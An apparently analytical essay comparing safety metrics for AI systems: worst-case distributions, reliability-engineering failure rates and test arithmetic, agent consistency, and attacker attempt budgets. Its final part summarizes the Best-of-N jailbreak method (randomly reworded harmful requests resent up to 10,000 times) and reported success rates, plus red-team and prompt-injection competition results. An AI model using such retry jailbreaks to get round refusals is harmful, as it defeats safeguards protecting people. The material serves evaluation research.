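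Worst-group scores are easy to compute and explain. One example is the highest of the break rates that Reflection AI published for different kinds of harm. However, the score depends heavily on how the prompts are grouped. If B's dangerous prompts are spread evenly over ten languages, a test by language gives every group 1%, so no language looks worse than another. If they all fall within chemistry questions, which make up 5% of traffic, a test by subject gives B a score of 20%. Partly for this reason, Li, Namkoong and Xia designed their method to cover every subpopulation above a minimum size without anyone having to name it.

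B's scores under all these sets are:

| Plausible set | B's score | Can it contain prompts that D never produces? |
|---|---|---|
| Only D | 1% | No |
| No prompt more than ten times as common | 10% | No |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence up to 0.144 nats | 10% | No |
| Wasserstein distance up to one changed word per prompt (order 1) | 21% | Yes |
| Named subjects, with all dangerous prompts in chemistry | 20% | Only if the tester adds them to a group |
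| Every distribution over the allowed prompts | 100% | Yes |

A scores 1% in every row. The ranking of A and B is the same in every row except the first, so a buyer choosing between them would not need to decide which set is right. A regulator would need to decide this to know whether B's failure rate could exceed 15%.

### Attackers with individual and shared budgets

Researchers call the attacker in Mądry and colleagues' min-max formula pointwise because it can change each input by up to ε. An attacker who chooses a distribution within a Wasserstein distance of ε of the original has one limit shared across all inputs, so it can make large changes to some by leaving others alone.

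Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, prove that the pointwise attacker is never the stronger of the two. If L is the loss, then for every order r of at least 1,

average under D of max over x′ within ε of x of L(x′) ≤ max over Q within Wasserstein distance ε of D of the average of L under Q.

To prove this, for each input x, let T(x) be the worst input within ε of x. Replacing every x with T(x) turns D into a new distribution whose average loss equals the left-hand side. No input moves further than ε, so the new distribution is within Wasserstein distance ε of D. It is therefore one of the distributions that the right-hand side maximizes over, so the right-hand side is at least as large as the left.

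When r is infinite, the distance depends on the largest movement instead of an average, so no input may move further than ε. The shared budget then gives the attacker no extra freedom, and the two sides are equal. In the five-word example with a budget of one word, the pointwise attacker can't reach any dangerous prompt, so B's failure rate stays at 1%. The attacker with a shared budget raises it to 21% when r is 1, 5% when r is 2 and 1.8% when r is 3, and the rate approaches 1% as r grows.

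The standard image attack is therefore already a test against the worst distribution in a particular plausible set. A system that does well against the shared budget is guaranteed to do at least as well against the pointwise attacker, provided someone has found the true maximum, which nobody can be sure of in practice. When Staib and Jegelka trained networks on handwritten digits, ordinary adversarial training with a multi-step attack produced the best resistance to pointwise attacks, ahead of training against the shared budget. They suggest that their programs may have missed the optimum, or that training against the stronger attacker reduced the networks' protection against pointwise attacks.

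Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, had more success by starting with networks that already resisted pointwise attacks and training them a little further against a shared budget of order 2. Resistance to shared-budget attacks improved and resistance to pointwise attacks held up, although the gains were smaller for networks first trained on tens of millions of artificial images. Their attack gets its extra strength from using none of the budget on images that the network already gets wrong, which leaves more for the others.

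Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, let the attacker choose a separate distribution of changes for each input. They wanted to train networks against a variety of attacks, because networks trained against one attack are often vulnerable to others. But they found that an attacker free to choose any distribution gains nothing from variety, because the average harm over many changes never exceeds the harm from the worst one. The attacker's best distribution therefore collapses onto that single change. To prevent this, they rewarded the attacker for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The resulting attacks were more varied than those of a standard attack program, and about as strong.

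*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) avoids the collapse by restricting the attacker to a given family of distributions for each input. The loss on an input is the failure rate under the worst distribution in its family, and the score is the average loss over inputs. For language models, the inputs could be harmful goals, and each distribution could be a jailbreak method that produces randomly varied prompts. The attacker picks the best method for each goal but does not control the random variation.

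Such a restriction makes the score easier to estimate. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if each family has at most k members, the number of examples needed to learn a reliable classifier grows only with the logarithm of k. If the attacker's changes are unrestricted, then for some learning problems no number of examples guarantees a reliable classifier. However, the restricted score covers only the methods in the family, not new ones an attacker invents.

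### Tolerating a small share of failures

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a different standard between the average and the worst case. They apply small random changes to an image and accept the classifier's performance if it is correct for all but a share ρ of them. They argue that a few rare changes cause most of the drawbacks of requiring the classifier to be correct every time. For one simple classification problem, they prove that the loss of ordinary accuracy shrinks towards zero as the number of input dimensions grows if ρ is fixed above zero, but not if ρ is zero.

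Their method's ranking on a standard set of small color photos depended heavily on the measure. With ρ at 1%, it handled 88.6% of images acceptably, the best of ten methods, compared with at most 82.9% for adversarial training. Against an attacker who searched for the worst change, its accuracy was 0.7%, the lowest of the ten, compared with 50% for the best adversarially trained network. Their network therefore suits a buyer concerned about camera noise but not one who expects attackers.

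Ignoring the worst share is also different from averaging over it. If a tester ignores the worst 1% of prompts and reports the highest failure probability among the rest, B scores 0%, because its dangerous prompts are the ones left out. If the tester averages over the worst 1%, B scores 100%. Robey and colleagues use this kind of average, called conditional value at risk, for training because it is easier to minimize and never lower than the measure that ignores the worst share. A safety tester has another reason to use it, since a developer shouldn't be able to get a perfect score by concentrating all the failures in the prompts that are ignored.

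### Why prepare for the worst distribution

A tester who is unsure which distribution will occur could give each one a probability and average over them. DRO requires a reason to prepare for the worst one instead. The usual justification starts with Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever color wins. No single estimate of the second urn's contents explains this preference, because if the chance of drawing red there is below 50%, the chance of drawing blue must be above 50%.

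In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) show that such preferences can still be consistent. They assume that a person can rank all options, that small changes in probability don't cause sudden reversals, and that the person prefers an option that is better in every circumstance. They add two less familiar conditions. The first is that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome doesn't change which one the person prefers. The second, uncertainty aversion, is that someone indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, flipping a coin to decide which color to bet on gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever the unknown urn contains.

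They prove that a person meets these conditions exactly when the person acts as if they considered a set of probability distributions, found each option's lowest expected utility over the set, and picked the option with the highest minimum. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility. If the set for the unknown urn runs from 30% to 70% red, a bet on either color has a worst-case chance of winning of 30%, which is less than 50%. DRO is the same rule with losses in place of utilities.

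The theorem shows that preparing for the worst distribution need not be a mistake, but not that everyone should do it. Someone who can put credible probabilities on the different ways traffic might change has little reason to accept uncertainty aversion, and would do better to average over them. The set of distributions in the theorem also comes from the person's own preferences, so two careful testers with the same evidence may use different sets.

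Kuhn and colleagues explain that mathematicians call a measure of financial risk coherent if it meets a short list of conditions for being sensible. Under a mild technical assumption, every coherent measure equals the worst average over some set of distributions. Conditional value at risk is coherent, so anyone who reports it has chosen a set of plausible distributions, as in DRO, whether or not they realize it.

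### Uses with language models

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) uses conditional value at risk as its main safety score for language models, averaging the harm scores of each model's worst 5% of prompts. The researchers gave 11 models 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects, so the worst 5% was about 45 prompts per model. Three judge models rated every answer for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability, and the researchers combined these ratings into one harm score per prompt. The results ranged from 1.69 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

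The researchers argue that averages hide important differences, but their results only weakly support this. The 11 models rank the same by average harm as by the worst 5%, except that two neighbors swap places. Gemini 1.5 Pro has an average of 0.46 and a tail score of 3.50, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an average of 0.45 and a tail score of 3.78. The researchers report that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, yet their table of overall scores contains no such pair. Two of the judges were also among the models tested, and one of them had the best score, although the judges were not told which model wrote each answer.

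The study is more useful as a guide to how such a score might work. When the researchers measured harm on a scale from 0 to 1, ten of the models had tail scores above 0.96, so they switched to a logarithmic scale to make the differences easier to see. They advise against a strict ranking. Instead, a buyer would set the highest tail score it can accept, exclude the models above it, and treat models whose margins of error overlap as tied. The researchers collected the prompts for being sensitive, so the worst 5% of them is not the worst 5% of any product's traffic.

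Other recent work uses DRO to train models. Direct preference optimization, a common training method, takes pairs of answers in which a person preferred one and makes that answer more likely relative to the other. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a robust version, which minimizes the loss under the worst distribution near the collected pairs. Training then concentrates on the kinds of examples the model handles worst, in case future users differ in language, region or background from those who supplied the data. The same work notes that the preferences may be systematically wrong, that the chosen distance may not match what people consider similar, and that caution about unlikely shifts can make the model less useful on average.

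*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) and *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) apply DRO to related ways of training on human preferences. *DRO-InstructZero* (Yangyang Li, 2025) leaves the model unchanged and uses a divergence set to choose its instructions. It searches for the instruction with the best average score under the worst nearby mix of test questions. The experiments covered tasks such as translation and fixing code, so they are evidence about reliability more than safety.

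### How large the set should be

Critics object that a tester can get almost any score by changing the size of the set. B scores 2% with a cap of two, 10% with a cap of ten and 100% with a cap of a hundred. Nothing about B determines which cap is right, so a developer who wants a good score can choose a small set and call it plausible.

Li, Namkoong and Xia reply that the tester can fix an acceptable failure rate and report α*, the smallest share of traffic for which the worst subpopulation still meets it. If the limit is 5%, B's α* is 20%, because B fails on exactly 5% of the worst fifth of its traffic and can fail more often on smaller shares. A meets the limit for subpopulations of every size. A customer who knows that hospitals make up 8% of users can see that B's result doesn't cover hospitals. Choosing an acceptable failure rate is still a judgement, but companies and governments are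 used to making it and can defend it in public.

When the tester has to fix a size, Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest using the smallest group that needs protection. In the warfarin data, a tester who wants good performance for patients aged 50 or over of every race would set the size, α, at 5%, because the smallest of these groups makes up 5% of the data. This also protects groups of similar size that the tester didn't name.

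One calculation can bound the worst-case loss for Wasserstein sets of every size. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) fixes the penalty λ in advance instead of searching for the best one, which gives an upper bound that rises linearly with the budget. In the five-word example, a penalty of 0.2 gives a bound of 1% plus 20 percentage points for every word in the average budget, and readers can use any budget they find plausible. The bound is tightest near one particular budget and may be loose elsewhere. It also requires the true inner maximum, which is computable for smooth networks and small changes to the input. No one can compute it for arbitrary rewordings of a prompt, so language models have no comparable certificate.

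Statisticians sometimes make the set of plausible distributions just large enough to contain the true one with high confidence, and shrink it as they collect more data. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from preparing for a real change in the distribution. A set built this way from ten million of last year's logged conversations would be tiny, and it would offer no protection if next year's users behaved differently.

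These replies deal with the size of the set better than with its shape. Gao and Kleywegt advise choosing a set that suits the application, and Li, Namkoong and Xia complain that researchers often choose one for mathematical convenience, which yields shifts that are hard to interpret. The shape can matter more than the size. A tester could pick a tenfold cap or a budget of 0.144 nats because both give B a score of 10%, without noticing that C's score is about 1,700 times as high under the budget. To choose between them, the tester needs evidence of how the mix of requests has changed in the past, or a reason to think that someone will change it deliberately.

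## The view that the failure rate in expected use is what counts

Reliability engineers usually work with the smallest plausible set, which contains only the expected-use distribution D. They estimate how people will use a system, measure how often it fails in that use, and compare that rate with a target chosen in advance. By this measure, the hypothetical systems A and B are equally safe, since each fails on 1% of ordinary traffic.

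Proponents argue that anything complicated enough to be useful can fail, so a buyer learns very little from proof that a failure exists. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applies this reasoning to a network that recognizes objects in front of a self-driving car. Such a network will almost certainly make some mistakes. A test that only checks whether it can make one would reject every candidate, and the manufacturer would still have to decide which is safe enough to sell.

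A failure rate also lets people compare a system with whatever it would replace. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) suggests that even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients, because human surgeons make mistakes fairly often. The robot's worst operation can't show whether it would reduce that risk, because it doesn't show how many patients would be harmed.

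### Profiles and targets

Engineers call D the operational profile. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, describes it as a quantitative account of how people will use a system, in practice a list of the system's operations with the probability of each. In a later StickyMinds article, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, he gives the example of a service that forwards phone calls. Processing fax calls made up 17% of its use, so it received 85 of the 500 test cases. During the test, a program triggers the operations at random in the same proportions. Musa also gives critical operations extra tests, and the tester then has to re-weight the results to get a failure rate in use.

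Few tests of language models use a profile of expected use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of outputs that passed or failed. They propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 80.6% of test prompts about violence and extremism and 84.8% of those asking for sexual content, but people ask for sexual content far more often. By the proposed formula, the model would wrongly answer a violent request in about 0.15% of all queries and a sexual one in about 0.90%. (The paper's table gives different figures for these two categories, which don't follow from its formula.) These are rough estimates, since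 benchmark prompts may be harder or easier to refuse than what real users type.

Engineers express the failure rate in different units for different kinds of system. Littlewood and Strigini recommend failures per hour for a system that continuously controls something dangerous. For a system that acts only in an emergency, such as a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, they recommend the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it doesn't work when needed. A filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot is similar to the shutdown system, and only the dangerous requests count as demands.

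IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical targets in both units. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
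| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The first column of figures is for systems needed at most about once a year, and the second is for systems in frequent or continuous use.

The best-known target in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, the strict end of SIL 4. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if one critical system only just met this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so the target is less excessive than it sounds.

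Targets like these account for severity. In a table by Musa, reproduced in course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, the target for a failure that would kill hundreds of people and cost over a billion dollars is one in a billion hours, and the target for a failure that would cost $1,000 is one in a thousand hours. In each row the expected loss, which is the allowed rate times the cost, is roughly a dollar an hour. A reader who thinks a catastrophe is worse than many small failures with the same total cost will want a stricter target for the catastrophe.

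### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a tester draws n independent inputs from the operational profile and the system handles all of them correctly. The failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

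p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the 95% upper bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

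By this rule, showing that a shutdown system reaches SIL 4 takes 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible if a simulator can generate them. Showing the same for a system in continuous use takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on a single machine. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but concedes that such testing can hardly demonstrate reliability that high.

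The rule assumes that the judge detects every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, so a thousand near-copies of one prompt may provide little more evidence than one trial.

### 275 million miles

The best-known use of this arithmetic is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse:

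n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one person died during that driving, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles by the same method.

This only shows that the death rate is below a limit. To estimate the rate itself to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not drive enough test miles before selling the cars to demonstrate safety in terms of deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to show that the injury rate is below a limit.

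Fleets have grown since then. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that human drivers would have had 55 more crashes involving a serious injury or death over the same distance in the same cities, which it describes as a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes compared with about 58, a difference far too large to be chance. So a company can collect this kind of evidence, but Waymo did so while carrying passengers. Companies also keep updating their software, so the early miles are evidence about an older system.

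### Why testing alone runs out

The most demanding reliability targets would take impractically long to test. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the average wait would be 114 years.

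Fixing bugs as they are found doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over six successive versions. If progress continued at that pace, the program would reach the flight-computer target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowdown in tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early and get fixed, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

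Littlewood and Strigini also work out what a clean record is worth to someone with no prior opinion about a system. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

This probability is one half when t equals t₀. So after a thousand hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another thousand without one. For an even chance of a billion more, the system would first have to run for a billion hours without a failure.

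Other evidence can help, but not enough. If a company's last ten products all met their target, and we again start from no opinion, the chance that the next one will is 11 in 12, which is much too low for an aircraft. Separate teams can also write several versions of a program that then vote on the output, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but run quickly in tests. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. This matters for language models, because a tester can run thousands of prompts in parallel. Thirty million prompts would be enough to show a failure rate below one in ten million, and a large developer could run that many.

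Once very long tests are feasible, the difficulty is in judging the answers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument after about 20 years and agreed that cheap computing had made such tests feasible. They wrote that this makes doubts about the test equipment, and about the program that decides which answers are correct, more important. A judge that wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless answers would raise about 300 false alarms in 30 million answers, and somebody would have to read them all. A judge that misses failures is worse, because nobody would know about them.

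They also complained that readers thought they had proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which no claim is credible. They had not, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They were harsher about standards that prescribe good development practices to address the problem. More than a decade after IEC 61508 appeared, its users still disagreed about what following the practices for a given SIL showed about a system's actual failure rate.

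### Adding what engineers already know

The figure of 275 million miles leaves out what a car company has usually learned about its cars before they go on the road. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate.

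*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only one limited statement of prior belief from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers". Of the many priors that fit this statement, the method finds the one that gives the least confidence after the test and reports that confidence. This applies the reasoning behind distributionally robust optimization to beliefs about the failure rate instead of mixes of inputs.

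When the test is clean, the worst prior has a simple form. Call the engineers' goal ε and the rate the assessor wants to rule out p. The worst prior puts the assessor's stated confidence on a failure rate of exactly ε and everything else just above p. After n clean miles, the odds in favor of ε have grown by a factor of about eⁿ⁽ᵖ⁻ᵋ⁾. For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, so

n = ln(19 / prior odds) / (p − ε).

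Here p is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and ε is a hundredth of that. An assessor who is 90% confident starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 69 million clean miles, while one who is 10% confident starts with odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million. Someone starting from even odds would need about as many as RAND's 275 million.

The method can therefore cut the testing to a quarter, but only if the assessor was nearly convinced already. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple backup system that stops the car safely and that engineers can check by conventional means. A hard-coded rule about which actions an AI agent may take could provide similar support, but it is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence in a refusal that a model learned in training. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than ε, however far the car drives without failure.

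Later work examines the assumptions about the data. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the requirement that tests be independent and treat the chance of failing right after a failure as a separate unknown. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study records that count failures without distinguishing their types. A car's safety monitor can brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should, and many logs would list both simply as errors. They found that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such records can be dangerously optimistic about the software. The pass-or-fail scores of most AI safety benchmarks leave out the same information if they count a mildly rude answer and a usable weapon recipe as one failure each.

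### Neural networks and AI agents

Webb and colleagues applied the failure rate to neural networks by asking what share of inputs break a rule, instead of whether any input does. The tester supplies the network, the rule and a probability distribution over inputs. If the share is zero, the network would also pass formal verification. If it isn't, the tester can estimate it with a sampling method designed for rare events, and so learn how common violations are. Their example is a network that steers an unmanned aircraft to avoid hitting another aircraft.

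The measured failure rate depends on the distribution of inputs. For images, Webb and colleagues suggest treating every small change to a photograph as equally likely, which is convenient but does not match the noise a camera produces. Zhao and other researchers have since tried to use the operational profile, meaning the distribution of inputs the network will receive in service. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often each cell will occur and how often the network fails within it, then multiply the two and add up the results. This works best when inputs have few dimensions, and nobody has a comparable way to divide up all possible prompts.

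Researchers studying AI agents have concentrated on whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 26 customer-service tasks and 165 general-assistant tasks. Agents often failed tasks they had completed on another run, even with the temperature set to 0 for the models that allow it. Accuracy had risen substantially over that period, but reliability had improved only a little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount, were much less frequent in the newest models. The researchers used only one software setup for each set of tasks, and stronger models have come out since, so the gap between the gains in accuracy and reliability may have changed.

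Five runs per task is also very few. An agent that succeeds all five times could still have a true failure rate of up to 45% on that task, by the exact version of the rule of three. The average over many tasks is more trustworthy than the result for any one task.

A popular measure of repeated success is pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task on all of k runs. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that it succeeds at least once.) If a tester has run the task n times and seen c successes, the standard estimate is

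pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 trials out of 10. The formula puts its pass^8 at 1/45, or 2.2%, and *AgentWorld* concludes that eight users in a row have only a 2.2% chance of all being served well. That is a misreading. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The formula is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but from ten trials it jumps about wildly. Nine successes would have given 20%, and ten would have given 100%.

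The measure also depends on whether the k runs repeat one task. As in the earlier example of 100 tries, System B is far more likely than System A to have no failures when every run repeats the same prompt, but not when each run uses a fresh prompt from the expected mix. The repeated-prompt figure is right for a company that runs the same job every night, while the fresh-prompt figure is right for a person who uses a general assistant.

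How much reliability is enough depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues think an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it acts alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that firms set a minimum for each measure before testing and not combine the measures into one score. It also recommends that they count forbidden actions that the agent attempted but a safeguard blocked. These attempts are more common than actual harm and so easier to measure.

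### When the profile is wrong

A failure rate is valid only for the usage profile it is based on. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that testers had no way to predict its reliability in one setting from tests in another.

Robotaxis are another example. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles overall, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. But in Austin, one of the four cities, the robotaxis crashed more often than people did, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Someone in Austin who relied on the overall figure would have been misled. The figures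 also don't cover country roads, since the cars drive only on city streets that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Musa answers that a profile with errors in it is much better than none. That is convincing as advice on where to spend testing effort, but less convincing as a defence of a safety claim, because an error in the profile can make the difference between an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one. If only the shares of the different operations are wrong, the tester can correct the overall failure rate by re-weighting the rate for each operation. That doesn't work if the requests within an operation have also changed, for instance because someone has started choosing them to cause failures.

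Engineers usually deal with such errors by leaving a safety margin. Musa advises considering release only when the measured failure rate has fallen to half the permitted rate. If no input becomes more than ten times as common as the profile assumed, which is the kind of cap used in the previous view, the failure rate can't rise more than tenfold. A tester who needs a rate below 1 in 1,000 under every such shift can therefore aim for 1 in 10,000 under the original profile, which takes 30,000 trials without a failure instead of 3,000. This is stricter than necessary for System A, because its rate wouldn't rise at all. This kind of margin also doesn't cover inputs that the profile left out.

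For physical products, engineers also use stress tests. They expose an aircraft's sensors to more extreme heat, cold and vibration than they expect in service, and if the sensors keep working, they can be confident about milder conditions. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this reasoning applies poorly to software because it requires a known source of stress and a system that gets steadily worse as the stress increases. Software typically fails on a particular combination of inputs that may not look stressful. They therefore consider stress tests useful for finding bugs but not for estimating reliability.

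Rabanser and colleagues' results suggest that this is also true of AI agents. When they made tools return errors or time out with a probability of 20%, most models did almost as well as before. Yet many of the same models did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Broken tools seem the harsher test, but doing well on it did not show that the agents could cope with different wording.

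A company can also deal with a doubtful profile by releasing the system gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Peter Bishop and colleagues for self-driving cars, in which a company starts with a small fleet and uses that fleet's clean record to justify a slightly larger fleet. Each stage replaces part of the assumed profile with data from real use, and few people are at risk while there is little evidence. A chatbot company could similarly give access to a limited group of users first. The approach depends on later users behaving like the early ones and on the company and the public being able to tolerate the first failure.

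## The view that the number of attempts an attacker needs is what counts

People who favor the fourth measure judge a system by how many attempts an attacker needs to break it. A failure rate in expected use counts each request once, but someone who is refused a forbidden answer can ask again, and a program can ask thousands of times overnight.

The usual score is ASR@N, the attack success rate when an attacker may try each goal N times and needs only one success. When N is 1, this is the average failure rate over the attacker's prompts. With no limit on N, it is the share of goals for which failure is possible, which is the strictest form of worst-case testing. Values of N between these extremes give intermediate scores, so the measure can still distinguish two systems that would both eventually fail. A tester can also report how many tries an attacker needs to reach a fixed success rate,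 such as 50%.

### Ten thousand tries at each request

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which used models that were new that year. The researchers sent each of 159 harmful requests to a model up to 10,000 times, varying the wording at random. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers read every answer it flagged. They counted an answer as a success if it contained information relevant to the request, even if incomplete.

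The attack succeeded on 89% of the requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% of those to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers sent Sonnet each request once in its original wording, it complied with one of the 159 (0.6%). Most of the successes took far fewer than 10,000 tries. With 100 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests to Sonnet and 50% of those to GPT-4o, where the tries cost about $9.

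After 500 tries, requests with varied wording had succeeded 3.5 times as often as exact repeats on Sonnet, and 22 times as often on GPT-4o. In the version published in 2025, Hughes and colleagues say that the attack also works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* gives a success rate of 69.2% after 3,000 tries for the smaller o1-mini, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o-mini.

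Blind retrying works much less well on some newer models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports about 50,000 attempts on each of two Anthropic models, using ready-made disguises that did not change in response to the model's answers. Claude Opus 4.8 gave 80 harmful answers (0.17% of attempts) and Claude Fable 5 gave 17 (0.04%).

These figures are shares of attempts, not of goals, so they don't determine ASR@N. If each attempt at each goal had a 0.04% chance of making Fable 5 fail, 1,000 attempts per goal would succeed at least once for 33% of the goals. If all 17 failures came from the same three goals, more attempts might not succeed on any others.

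Human attackers do better than fixed disguises, at least against some models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which contestants tried to hijack AI agents by prompt injection. They succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 140 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success against Opus and about 8 against Gemini.

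### Retrying as a change of distribution

The attacker's budget is closely related to the worst plausible distribution. For a single goal, let an attempt be one wording of the request together with the random choices the model makes while answering. Let D(z) be the probability of attempt z when the attacker tries once, and let p be the total probability of the attempts that succeed.

Now let the attacker make N independent attempts and keep one, choosing a success if there is one. Let Q(z) be the probability that the attacker ends up keeping z. The attacker can keep z only if it came up in at least one of the N tries, and the chance of that is at most N × D(z). So

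Q(z) ≤ N × D(z).

No attempt is more than N times as common under Q as under D. Q therefore belongs to the plausible set that caps how common anything can become, with a cap of N. The worst distribution in that set gives every successful attempt N times its usual weight, until successes make up everything. Its failure rate is Np, or 1 if Np is greater than 1. The attacker's actual chance can't be higher than this, so

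1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ min(1, Np).

(The right-hand side is also the conditional value at risk for the worst 1/N of attempts.)

The two sides are close when success is rare. For 10,000 tries they are:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of success in 10,000 tries | Failure rate under the worst distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100% |
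| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 100% |

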